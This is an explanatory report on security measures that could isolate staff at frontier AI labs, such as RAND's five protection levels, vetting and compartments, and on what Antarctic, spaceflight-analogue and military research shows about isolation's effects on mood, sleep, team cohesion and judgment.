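# Screening and supporting staff in high-stakes, isolated AI research teams

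## Why AI research teams may come to resemble isolated crews

For decades, national Antarctic programs, space agencies and the armed forces have depended on small groups of people who do dangerous or secret work under close watch, often far from home. These organizations select people for the work, monitor them while they do it, and try to help them when it wears them down. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now face a similar problem. Foreign governments and rival companies want what the labs' researchers know, and the strictest ways to protect that knowledge from theft restrict whom the researchers talk to, where they travel and, in the extreme case, where they live.

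If AI research teams come to resemble isolated crews, security will be the reason. Such a crew occupies an isolated and confined environment, a place where a small group lives and works together, cut off from outside contact and unable to leave easily. No AI lab strictly fits this description, and AI researchers mostly work in ordinary offices.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

A lab's best-known secret is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Weights come as a large file, so a lab can keep them on a few guarded servers and off everyone's laptop. Research methods are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report from the US research organization RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to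 build. One insight may exist at the same time in code, design documents, chat threads and the memory of everyone who worked on it.

Some insights take up tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes them fairly hard to steal, but others can be explained in a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop cited the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, as an idea compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The RAND team found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a lab cannot assume that its most valuable insights will be the hardest to steal.

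Training methods are also very valuable. Stolen weights give a thief only one model, whereas a thief with the chips and engineers to use a stolen training method can improve every model they train afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalog 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain insights. Six are additions to RAND's earlier list for weights, and several of those six involve only ordinary human contact. Someone might read a screen over a researcher's shoulder. A former employee might take a job elsewhere without realizing that part of what they remember is proprietary. A friendly stranger at a conference might steer the conversation toward technical details, which intelligence services call elicitation. The workshop participants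 consistently ranked human intelligence operations as their highest-priority threat.

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorized access causes harm, on purpose or by mistake, so the term covers many more people than spies. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* quotes a US definition that includes harm an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". That includes a loyal researcher who unwittingly reveals sensitive information over dinner.

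### What five levels of protection would ask of staff

The RAND team sorts defenses into five cumulative security levels and matches each to an attacker. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. Level 3 should stop ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a disgruntled employee. Level 5 is meant to stop a state's top-priority operation, with about a thousand specialists, years of work and up to $1 billion.

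Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the scheme "descriptive rather than prescriptive". A lab can use it to look up what protecting a given insight against a given attacker would probably take. They leave open whether the lab should provide that protection, and they do not recommend that any company house its researchers on site.

The first two levels change little in a researcher's life. Level 2 brings security training, a formal procedure for people who leave, and protection for whistleblowers, and teams share sensitive work only with other teams that need it.

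At level 3 the lab starts running background checks on new hires for sensitive roles and making random spot checks of desks and devices. Software monitors each account and flags activity that is unusual for that account. The lab also divides its research into compartments, each open only to named people, who may not share the information with colleagues outside. Defense contractors already work under many of these measures.

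The RAND team illustrates compartments with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how another team's training recipe depends on it:

- With no controls, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.
- At level 2, her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary.
- At level 3, a member of the other compartment writes a version with the techniques removed and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert, because these two groups have never exchanged material before.
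- At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique marker that would identify her if it leaked.
- At level 5, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment. The summary reaches her side on removable media, at a designated handoff point, under a two-person rule.

The example is meant to show how an attacker's options shrink. It also shows how, for Dr. Chen, a working relationship with a colleague is replaced by a series of forms.

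Level 4 extends into private life. A security team would compare building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications to look for changes in someone's usual pattern. Staff with access to the most sensitive insights would report any relationship that could expose them to a conflict of interest or to coercion. They would need approval for trips abroad, submit papers and posts for review, work remotely only from approved fixed locations and be searched when leaving secure rooms. People in high-privilege roles would also take mandatory vacations and rotate through different duties. The stated purpose of these absences and rotations is detection rather than welfare, since a stand-in may notice irregularities that the usual person has hidden.

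Level 5 would limit the most sensitive work to people with a government security clearance or something equivalent. It would end remote work on insights, forbid discussing them outside approved areas and restrict travel, with some destinations off-limits for certain roles. Staff "might be required to live onsite or adjacent to facilities", which would reduce unsupervised contact with outsiders and allow more continuous oversight. The wording is tentative, but on-site living is the point at which an AI team would start to meet the definition of an isolated and confined environment.

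Twenty experts informed these five levels. Most came from security engineering, security management, hardware or human intelligence. One worked in AI research and one in AI safety, and nobody listed came from medicine or psychology. The experts disagreed about whether the protection at higher levels justifies the damage to productivity, collaboration and culture, but none of the personnel measures at any level concerns staff health. The framework is therefore a decent guide to what a security department might want, but it is of little use for predicting how the measures would affect staff.

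### What labs had adopted by late 2026

The public record here is a patchy mix of press reports and company statements. OpenAI was tightening security by mid-2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas, disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks and divided its projects more strictly, and teams found it harder to work together afterwards.

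*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Financial Times investigation, describes "tented spaces" and turnstiles inside OpenAI's offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but did not say publicly what the vetting involves. It has also recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic reported that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after they join.

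Job advertisements are further evidence of this. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the recruitment-data company Revelio Labs counted 33 insider-risk postings at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI's count rose from 9 to 22 in a year. These figures don't show how many people were hired, though, and a former Secret Service agent quoted in the article thinks both companies are struggling to fill the jobs.

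By contrast, AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who described a much looser company. They said anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories, and one of the five confirmed that it had restricted access to sensitive work. In August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security, according to one person familiar with the matter.

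A lab is hard to place at a single level on this evidence. Fingerprint scans and disconnected networks are RAND level 4 measures, but letting most engineers browse the code falls short of the need-to-know practice at level 2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an opinion piece from mid-2026, puts the leading labs at roughly level 3, but it uses RAND's general security scale, and a lab can guard its weights much better than its methods. Whistleblower protection, a level 2 measure, has also advanced. Drew reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI had updated its rules after similar steps at Anthropic.

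Other measures remain proposals. Security officers in Huxiu's article suggest checks on employees' finances and social lives, and even lie-detector tests. In October 2026, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device in an executive meeting room. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) covered the case in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* and reported researchers' calls for tighter limits on what employees can access. Support for staff gets much less attention. As an exception, *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that labs survey their employees before tightening controls, and offer counseling and ethics advisers to safety and security teams.

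Nothing public suggests that any lab houses its researchers on site or bans them from traveling. Competition may keep labs from doing either for some time. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", and level 5 would slow a lab down a great deal. But secure buildings and clearance programs take years to set up, and the RAND team advises any lab that might eventually need them to start planning now.

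### Three places to look for evidence

No AI team has lived under level 5 conditions, so evidence of how those conditions would affect people has to come from other fields, three of which have long records.

Antarctic stations come closest to natural isolation. For decades, researchers have followed overwintering crews, who stay at a station through the months when nobody can arrive or leave. Crew members have real jobs to do, and most passed medical and often psychological screening first. Spaceflight analogues are studies on Earth that reproduce some conditions of a space mission, usually isolation and confinement. They allow closer measurement than a polar station does, but they use very small groups of volunteers who know that the mission is a simulation.

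Members of US nuclear weapons units are often not isolated, but they work under a personnel reliability program, the military's system for certifying and continuously evaluating people who work with nuclear weapons. They may lose the right to do the job if they admit to a problem, which gives them a motive to hide or misstate it. A lab that monitors its staff for risk could create the same motive even if they are not isolated.

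Burnout, which is exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness after prolonged work stress, occurs in all of these settings and in ordinary offices. It doesn't require isolation, so staff in AI labs could already experience it.

### How the conditions compare

| | Frontier AI lab, 2026 | AI lab at RAND level 5 | Antarctic winter | Spaceflight analogue | US nuclear missile unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
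| Nights | At home | Possibly on site | At the station | In the habitat | At home between shifts |
| Leaving | Can resign, often to a rival | Can resign, with lasting secrecy duties | Almost impossible until transport returns | Volunteers can withdraw | Bound by military service |
| Outside contact | Free, except about the work | Restricted travel, monitored contact | Remote only | Limited by design | Free off duty, except about the work |
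| Monitoring | Accounts and access, with vetting at some labs | Accounts, travel and relationships | Station leader and doctor | Researchers, intensively | Continuous evaluation of fitness |

The conditions in the first column differ greatly from those in the Antarctic column. Most AI staff go home at night, see friends outside AI, and can quit. Many could quickly get an offer from a competitor. A mechanic spending the winter at an Antarctic station who falls out with the station leader in May cannot leave. Findings about Antarctic crews may therefore overstate what would happen to AI teams.

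Other conditions are harsher than the table suggests. AI researchers may be unable to discuss their working day with a partner, and many work long hours. Researchers who break confidence can lose their jobs. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what the company called a "breach of trust", after they had accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. Some AI researchers also believe that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of a serious risk of biological attacks with "casualties potentially in the millions or more", a passage quoted in Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). Polar crews have no comparable burden. Missile crews do, but they look after weapons that already exist, whereas AI researchers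 who fear a catastrophe are helping to create the technology that could cause it.

The nuclear units are probably the nearest match for labs as they stood in late 2026, because their members sleep at home, know dangerous secrets and could lose their work if someone judges them unfit. The Antarctic and spaceflight findings would apply more strongly to a lab that moved toward level 5. They may also apply, less strongly, to a team that works most evenings under secrecy rules and gradually stops seeing anyone else.

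## What isolation does to mood and to teams

The men of the *Belgica* expedition of 1898–99 were the first people to spend a winter in Antarctica. Their physician, Frederick Cook, described low mood, irritability, poor sleep and trouble concentrating, which almost every wintering party has had since. Researchers now call this the winter-over syndrome. Some people also become absent-minded or drift into a mild trance, which crews call "long-eye" or the "Antarctic stare".

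Palinkas's review *On the Ice* draws together four decades of research, including data on more than 1,100 Americans who had wintered in Antarctica since 1963. It includes interviews with the 1989 winter crew at McMurdo, an American station that keeps about 200 people through the winter. Of those interviewed, 64.1% reported some trouble with sleep, 62.1% had felt depressed, 51.5% had difficulty with concentration or memory, and 47.6% had been more irritable than usual.

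Those numbers sound worse than they are, because they include people who had a problem only mildly or briefly during a winter of about six months. They also have no comparison group at home, where many office workers would report a period of poor sleep over the same months. Palinkas describes most of the symptoms as relatively mild, and only a small minority of crew members needed clinical help.

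Crew members also told researchers that isolation and confinement were harder to live with than the cold, the dark or the altitude. This matters for comparisons with a secure office, which could reproduce the isolation and confinement but not the climate.

### Darkness, hormones or the calendar

Darkness is the simplest explanation for the timing of the symptoms. In 1991, mild seasonal depression became more common between late summer and midwinter at three American stations. The stations differ a lot in temperature and in how confined people are, so Palinkas suspected the loss of daylight, which affects all three.

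Cold may also affect mood by changing thyroid hormone levels. In a group of 22 Antarctic residents, mood was worst in November and July and best in March, and levels of thyroid-stimulating hormone followed almost the same pattern. November falls in the bright season, so darkness can't explain the low mood that month. But 22 people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the correlation doesn't show that the hormone changes affected mood.

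*Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* explains the theory behind the third-quarter effect. Mood dips after the halfway point because the novelty has worn off and a long stretch still lies ahead, then lifts in the last quarter as the end comes into view. In theory, the effect depends on the share of the mission that has passed, not on the mission's length or the climate, so it should appear in a sealed building in Houston as readily as at the South Pole.

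These explanations are hard to separate in Antarctica. Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018) point out in *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* that the third quarter coincides with midwinter for wintering crews. A slump at that point therefore fits every explanation.

The largest test of the third-quarter effect found evidence against it. *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel* (Hawkes and Norris, 2017) pooled 21 studies with 1,826 participants. If the theory were right, negative mood would have peaked in August or September, but it didn't. Mood was worse at the start than at the end of both summer and winter deployments. Nerves before the mission may partly explain this. In a 14-day confinement study, *Effects of isolation, crowding, and different psychological countermeasures on crew behavior*, questionnaires picked up negative changes only during the preparations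 and on the first day.

Smaller studies differ on when mood worsens. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions*, a systematic review, found that negative mood rose in the third quarter in three of seven teams. Le Roy, Martin-Krumm and colleagues (2024), in *The right stuff*, followed 17 people through a year at the French station Dumont d'Urville. They adapted well in midwinter but showed strain in the last quarter and still did two days after returning. Even then, their scores for stress and psychological problems were no worse than normal. Palinkas's review describes symptoms that peak at midwinter and ease in the third quarter, but also South Pole crews whose mood stayed worse from July to October.

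The third-quarter effect is probably not a general rule. Some crews do struggle after the midpoint, but a manager who waited until then to check on people would miss many who needed help.

### Psychological hibernation

Low mood may not be the main change in midwinter. Sandal and colleagues studied 27 members of two crews at Concordia, a French-Italian station 1,000 km inland that nobody can reach from February to November. Every month the participants filled in questionnaires about their mood and how they dealt with problems. The researchers expected people to stop tackling problems directly and start avoiding them in the darkest months.

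People used every measured coping strategy less in midwinter. They did less active problem solving, but they also did less to avoid problems, distract themselves or tell themselves that things could be worse. Positive feelings such as enthusiasm and interest dipped too, then recovered. Negative feelings stayed low all year.

Sandal and colleagues suggest that the crews had gone into a kind of psychological hibernation, becoming flat and somewhat indifferent to save effort. Nathan Smith, one of the three, thinks this could be a sensible response to stress that people can't control but expect to end. In Paxton's *Antarctic researchers enter a state of 'psychological hibernation', study finds*, Smith adds that it used to be dangerous, because someone in that state may react slowly when conditions change. It is less dangerous now because modern stations are comfortable and well protected.

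Hibernation is only one possible interpretation of the data, though. People may have had fewer problems to cope with in the quietest months. They may also have been reluctant to report distress, which Sandal and colleagues suggest as a reason the negative scores stayed flat. The recovery was also uneven, since positive mood rose again over the last five months but active problem solving hardly did.

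If the interpretation is right, anyone who monitors a team by looking for distress may miss hibernation, because a hibernating crew member isn't upset and doesn't complain. The visible signs are less enthusiasm and less effort on problems, which a busy manager could easily mistake for calm.

### Crews with cliques and crews with a core

How a crew divides into groups may also affect how its members feel. At the South Pole in the early 1990s, researchers asked the members of three successive winter crews to sort their crewmates into groups, then compared the results with mood questionnaires from the same winters.

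One crew had split into cliques named after the places where people spent their free time. The "Biomed", "Library" and "Bar" groups had five members each, and six people belonged to none of them. Another crew had a core of sixteen people who saw themselves as one group. Five more kept close ties with it, and six were more independent. The third crew was fairly united but had recognizable subgroups.

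The crew with cliques was more tense, depressed and angry than the crew with a core, and it stayed that way all winter. The mixed crew fell in between. Palinkas also reports that complaints of fatigue and confusion were more common in crews with cliques.

The finding is plausible, but it rests on only three crews, one of each type. A single bad leader or a run of broken equipment in one of those winters could have produced the same result. Bad feeling could also have caused the cliques, since people who are already angry with each other tend to stop sitting together. The finding is a reason to monitor cliques, but it can't show that breaking them up would improve anyone's mood.

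Being socially isolated within the group didn't appear to do much harm. At McMurdo in 1989, people with poor ratings for emotional stability and performance were no more isolated than anyone else. Over the winter, people at the South Pole gave and asked for less advice. Palinkas suggests that they doubted they could help and feared taking on troubles like their own. Those who were satisfied with their support had fewer depressive symptoms, but that support included family and friends at home.

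### People who do well

Some people feel better as the winter goes on. Among 657 men who wintered between 1963 and 1974, symptoms grew worse from early to late winter in 63.0%, stayed the same in 8.5%, and eased in 28.4%. The men who improved tended to have less need for company and affection. Apart from sleep problems, symptoms were milder at the harsher stations, the opposite of what one would expect if the environment were the main cause.

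The most-cited benefit in Palinkas's review is better health after returning home. The review compares 328 Navy men who wintered at small stations with 2,396 who had volunteered and passed the same screening but received other assignments because there were too few places. Over an average of about five years, the men who had wintered had 20% fewer first hospital admissions. Admissions for mental disorders were 36% lower, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

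This is a better comparison than most in the field because both groups wanted to go and had qualified, but the Navy didn't choose who went at random. The men who wintered also had 73% fewer admissions for tumors, and it's hard to see how a winter in Antarctica could prevent cancer. More likely, they were healthier to begin with, or there were few tumor admissions to compare. The study is decent evidence that wintering did these men no lasting harm, but much weaker evidence that it improved their health.

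### Six men in a sealed building

Mars-500 tested confinement without the polar climate. From June 2010 to November 2011, a research institute in Moscow kept six male volunteers in a mock spacecraft for 520 days. Three were from Russia, two from the European Space Agency and one from China. They had normal air pressure but no daylight, and their food and water were limited. Their messages to mission control arrived with realistic delays. Halfway through, three of them simulated a landing on Mars.

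Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, measured the men's sleep continuously with wrist sensors. Each week the men also took a reaction test and answered questions about mood, stress and conflict. Nobody dropped out, and there was no psychiatric emergency. On average the crew slept 7.39 hours a day and had a depression score of 2.2 out of 100. The individual records look very different from the averages:

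| Crew member | Sleep | Mood and conflict |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Slept at night and napped by day, 7.94 hours in all | No depressive symptoms in any week |
| *b* | Drifted onto a day of about 25 hours | No depressive symptoms in any week |
| *c* | Stable | No depressive symptoms in any week |
| *d* | Stable, 7.79 hours | Almost no depressive symptoms |
| *e* | Kept to a 24-hour day | Depressive symptoms in 93% of weeks, and 51% of all reported conflicts |
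| *f* | Worsening insomnia, 6.54 hours | Highest stress ratings, and 34% of all reported conflicts |

Two men, *e* and *f*, reported 85% of the conflicts. Only *c* and *d* went through the 17 months without distress or disturbed sleep, and the others most often named them as the people they talked to. Because *a* and *b* kept unusual hours, one or the other was on a different schedule from the rest of the crew for a fifth of the mission. The differences appeared early and lasted. Stable differences between the men accounted for more than half of the variation in their answers, so a supervisor who looked only at the crew's average would have seen a healthy team throughout.

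The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and 8 with each other, though they may have found it easier to complain about a distant controller than about someone they lived with. Conflicts with mission control peaked around the simulated landing. Basner and colleagues recommend involving controllers more in pre-mission training, and think more autonomy for the crew might also reduce friction.

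We also can't be sure who was really distressed. Before the mission, the men took a test of how far people shade their answers to make a good impression. Crew member *e*, who reported nearly all the depression, had by far the lowest score. He may have been unhappier than the others, or only more willing to admit it.

Even the timing is disputed. Basner and colleagues found more depressive symptoms and confusion in the second half of the mission, mainly because of *e*, and concluded that there was no third-quarter effect. Palinkas saw a similar pattern at the South Pole, with mood worse throughout the second half, and counted it as support for the effect. *During the Long Way to Mars*, whose first author was one of the six crew members, draws on his log and on interviews with the crew. It describes two or three happy months, followed by low spirits that lifted as the landing approached. It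 reports that monotony then set in, and that the men slept badly once they realized almost half of the mission still lay ahead. This account closely resembles the third-quarter effect, although it describes the same crew that Basner and colleagues studied.

### NASA's newer results

A single crew of six can't show what is typical, so NASA researchers used the same set of questionnaires, performance tests and biological measures with many small teams and pooled the results. *Summary Results From the Assessment of Psychology in Extreme Environments (APEX) Standardized Suite* (Bell, Miller and colleagues, April 2026) covers 121 people in 40 teams. Some were astronauts who spent 150 to 350 days in space, and the rest were volunteers who spent 45 to 240 days in simulations on Earth.

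Nobody in the sample had clinically elevated depression. Positive mood declined over time, much as it did at Concordia before midwinter. Negative mood and stress varied widely from person to person and seemed to depend more on particular events than on time in isolation.

That last result is probably the most useful one for an employer. If stress follows events, such as an equipment failure or bad news from home, rather than building up with time, then what happens to a team and how quickly someone responds matter more than the length of the stint. The 14-day confinement study found the same thing on a much smaller scale. The people caught up in particular incidents had the strongest negative reactions.

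The evidence is still thin in places. Bell and colleagues have published only a short summary, which doesn't give effect sizes or list the events. Their 121 participants came from 40 teams of three to nine members each. Those teams must have had more than 121 members in total, so some members evidently didn't take part, and they may have differed from those who did.

The pooled missions also lasted less than a year. NASA has since finished a longer one, the second mission of its Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA). On October 31, 2026, four volunteers left a mock Mars habitat in Houston after 378 days. *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) describes a year without windows or real-time calls to family and friends. Messages took 13 to 22 minutes each way, and the crew had a simulated two-week communications blackout.

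The mission has not yet produced findings on mood or teamwork. Two weeks of debriefs followed the exit, according to Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (2026). In mid-November, NASA's *Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA)* page listed news items, crew reflections and audio diaries, but no results paper. The diaries are cheerful, but people recording for a public podcast have good reason to sound cheerful. In NASA's *CHAPEA 2* (2026), an episode of that podcast, Suzanne Bell explained that the agency ran a second mission so as not to "chase after something we saw with one crew". Together, the two missions will give NASA year-long data from only eight people.

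### Why older and newer results disagree

At McMurdo in 1989, 62.1% of those interviewed had felt depressed, but nobody in NASA's pooled sample was clinically depressed. Much of the difference comes from how depression was measured. The McMurdo interviews counted any low spell, while NASA counted only scores above a clinical threshold, so one crew could easily produce both results in the same winter.

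Antarctic stations have also become far more comfortable, and astronauts get support that no polar mechanic had in 1989. The NASA evidence review *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders* (Dev, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) mentions care packages and private conferences with psychologists for crews on the International Space Station. It reports mild mood and anxiety problems in space, but no behavioral emergencies. A lab that isolated its staff without comparable support shouldn't expect the same record.

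It is unclear whether longer isolation is more dangerous. Dev and colleagues expect the risk to rise with duration, based partly on anecdotes and expert consensus. Bell and colleagues found that duration mattered less than events, but none of the missions they studied lasted longer than 350 days. In the systematic review of team dynamics, the two teams followed for more than a year both reported worsening mood about a year in. Two teams are very limited evidence, but they are a reason not to apply NASA's reassuring results to assignments lasting several years.

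Nearly all of these findings also rely on what people chose to report. In the 14-day study, questionnaires showed no increase in anxiety, but sensors and recordings showed several people sleeping less and faces expressing more anger and sadness. Isolated crews are therefore probably somewhat more distressed than questionnaires indicate, though nobody knows by how much.

### What an AI team would share

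An AI team would escape several of the Antarctic stressors. It would have daylight, and its members would not have to breathe thin air or adapt their thyroid function to polar cold. At the South Pole station, which stands at 2,835 meters, researchers have recorded a complete loss of the deepest stage of sleep. The Antarctic figures for poor sleep are therefore a bad guide to how people would sleep in a lab, and the seasonal pattern is irrelevant.

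Isolated AI researchers could lack privacy, as staff at Antarctic stations do. People at McMurdo complained about constant gossip and spent as much as 60% of their leisure time alone in their rooms. Researchers living on site under RAND's level 5 might do the same, and a security team would also be watching them. They would see the same people at work and at leisure. In Antarctica, this meant that people who quarreled with a supervisor still saw that supervisor at dinner. Staff who sleep at home can get away from such conflicts, provided they still have friends outside the lab.

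Friction with headquarters may be the closest match, because it can arise with little or no isolation. Palinkas describes Navy construction workers at McMurdo who lost many of their duties to a civilian contractor after decisions in Washington, and then had to rely on the civilians' goodwill for tools and workspace. The two groups got on well, but the Navy workers resented having so little control over their own jobs. A researcher who needs a security officer's permission to travel, publish or read a colleague's results could well come to resent the people who write the rules.

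Separating staff into compartments might add another problem, because it looks a little like a crew splitting into cliques. But nobody has tested whether groups an employer creates have the same effect as groups people choose, and colleagues in different compartments can still have lunch together. Secrecy also limits where people can turn for help, since the only colleagues allowed to hear the details would be under the same strain.

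Antarctic and space crews have one advantage over an AI team because they know roughly when they're going home. *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review, reports a suggestion that the third-quarter effect may occur only when stress has a fixed end. Secret AI work usually has no such date, so a research team might never have a third-quarter slump, but it wouldn't have the lift in mood at the end either. Smith's argument that hibernation is a healthy response also assumes that people know things will get better.

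## How judgment degrades under fatigue and isolation

Low mood doesn't necessarily make people worse at mental work. In 2011, researchers followed a winter crew at Concordia and found that members who exercised little felt less motivated and more strained as the year went on, but the crew's scores on cognitive tests did not change.

A tired or isolated person may react more slowly, may not notice having slowed down, and may make worse decisions. Someone can have any of these problems without the others, though people often treat them as one. Researchers have measured speed and attention many times, awareness of impairment less often, and the quality of real decisions only rarely.

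### Speed and attention in orbit

The best data on astronauts come from *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* (Dev, Khader and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 25 astronauts took ten short computer tests of memory, reasoning, attention, spatial skill, emotion recognition and willingness to take risks. They took the tests before launch, about a month into the flight, about a month before coming home, and twice in the month after landing.

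The astronauts became slower on three tests and more cautious on a fourth, but there was no general decline, and accuracy held steady on every individual test that scored it. The table shows the average change from before launch in standard deviations, which measure how widely the astronauts' own scores varied at the start.

| Test | Early in flight | Late in flight | A month after landing |
|---|---|---|---|
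| Speed at spotting a pattern shown two steps earlier | −1.24 | −1.06 | −1.24 |
| Speed at matching symbols to digits | −0.79 | −0.73 | −0.33 |
| Speed at pressing a key when a counter appears | −0.53 | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Risk taken when inflating a virtual balloon that may pop | −0.20 | −0.88 | −0.96 |

Some of these changes are large, although the slowing on the counter test was statistically clear only early in the flight. Astronauts who took longer still answered correctly, which is a reasonable trade unless the task has to be done quickly. About 12% of individual scores during and after the flight counted as low by a common clinical cutoff, but Dev and colleagues saw no sign that this rate was higher than in healthy people on Earth.

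The study could have missed some impairment. The astronauts kept getting faster on several tests, probably through practice, which can hide a small decline. Nobody tested them in their first days in orbit, when adjustment is hardest. The results also don't separate the effects of isolation from those of weightlessness and other conditions of spaceflight, and nobody knows how much the slowing on some tests affected the astronauts' work.

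### Antarctic crews and their brains

Barkaszi, Takács and colleagues (2016), in *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions*, tested the 13 men of the same 2011 Concordia crew about every six weeks. In one task the men judged whether a tone was long or short while ignoring occasional changes in pitch. In the other they reported which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows beside it. The men got faster, and the brain-wave measures most closely tied to attention didn't change, although the researchers had expected attention to suffer in the dark months.

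Barkaszi and colleagues' data are not enough to support their conclusion that the Antarctic conditions had no negative effect on cognition. People get faster at such tasks with practice, and the study had no comparison group to show how much faster the men should have become. Only 9 to 11 of the men had usable data, depending on the measure.

The Max Planck Society's *How extreme environmental conditions affect the human brain* (2019) describes a study that compared nine expedition members at Neumayer III, a German Antarctic station, with nine controls who took the same tests. The expedition members stayed for 14 months and were cut off from the outside world for nine of those months. Their dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in memory and spatial thinking, shrank by an average of 7.2%, according to the review *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*. Those who lost more tissue also improved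 less with practice on tests of spatial ability and attention. Without controls or brain scans, the expedition members might simply have appeared to be improving.

Live Science's *Lonely Antarctic Expeditions Shrink People's Brains* reports that levels of a protein that supports nerve cell growth had dropped within three months. They eventually fell by about 45% and were still low six weeks after the expedition. The lead researcher, Alexander Stahn, urged caution because so few people took part.

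A larger study has since found something similar at Concordia. *Measuring the impact of loneliness and social isolation on our brains* (Horvath, 2025) reports that 25 crew members had less volume in some brain areas right after the winter, and that most of the changes had reversed six months later. Crew members who slept better lost less volume. The article presents this as evidence about loneliness, but crews at Concordia also breathe thin air and spend months without sun. Thin air can't explain the Neumayer result, since that station is near sea level on a floating ice shelf, but darkness and monotony might.

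None of these scans shows that anyone made a worse decision.

Sleep loss looks like a more immediate concern than isolation. *Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction* reports that up to two weeks of confinement in NASA's mock spacecraft in Houston had no clear effect on scores on the ten-test battery the astronauts took, though practice may have hidden a small effect there too. But a single night without sleep measurably impaired sustained attention.

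### Feeling fine on too little sleep

Hans Van Dongen of the University of Pennsylvania led the best-known experiment on sleep loss. His team randomly assigned 48 healthy volunteers to eight, six or four hours of sleep a night for two weeks, or to three days without sleep, according to Science News' *Sleep debt exacts deceptive cost*.

Performance in the six-hour and four-hour groups kept getting worse as the days went by, but their sleepiness ratings rose at first and then nearly leveled off. soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* reports that three days awake raised ratings on a standard sleepiness scale by more than two points, while two weeks of short nights raised them by only about one. The four-hour group was considerably more impaired than the six-hour group but felt about as tired.

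In all four groups, lapses of attention rose with the total time people had spent awake beyond about 16 hours a day. Someone who loses two hours of sleep every night will therefore have more lapses as the nights add up, even if no single night seems bad.

Van Dongen's team inferred from the ratings that people were largely unaware of their impairment, but people can feel only slightly sleepy without believing that they are performing well. *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* asked young adults about their performance directly. After sleeping too little, they said that they had tried harder on an attention test but done worse, and their performance was in fact worse.

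The two results are compatible if people notice the first bad nights and then get used to them. The second study suggests that awareness may fade when short nights are repeated. If so, a researcher would be a worse judge of their own condition in the second week of a difficult project than on the second day.

Sleep loss also affects some people much more than others. According to *Healthy Adults Display Long-Term Trait-Like Neurobehavioral Resilience and Vulnerability to Sleep Loss*, about a third of healthy adults become badly impaired after even moderate sleep loss, while about a third show little or no impairment after severe loss. These differences remain fairly stable when people are retested. A team leader who copes well on five hours of sleep may not see why anyone else would struggle.

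The astronaut study found no relationship between hours of sleep and test scores, which seems to contradict the sleep experiments. The experiments are much better evidence because the researchers controlled how long people slept. The astronauts reported only the previous night's sleep, which is a poor measure of a sleep debt built up over weeks. Dev and colleagues also cite an earlier space station study in which astronauts who had slept five hours or less did worse on a test of sustained attention.

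Isolation may distort people's view of themselves in a similar way. In *Living on the edge*, people who had been isolated for long periods described a world that had shrunk to a "goldfish bowl", where small daily events felt enormous. Most realized only afterwards that they had lost perspective on certain things. Hindsight may have shaped these recollections, but they suggest that isolated people need someone else to tell them when their judgment is slipping.

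### Falling out with mission control

Space crews often come into conflict with mission control. The psychiatrist Nick Kanas has studied an explanation called displacement, in which people who are tense or unhappy within a small group take it out on outsiders because a quarrel with a crewmate would be much harder to live with.

Kanas's first large study took four and a half years and covered joint American and Russian missions to the Mir space station. Each week, 13 crew members and 58 mission control staff filled in questionnaires about mood and group climate (*Psychosocial issues in space*). SpaceRef (2001) reported that displacement was the biggest barrier to good relations between the crews and the ground. *Psychological and sociological effects of spaceflight* reports similar findings from a follow-up on the International Space Station with 17 crew members and 128 people on Earth.

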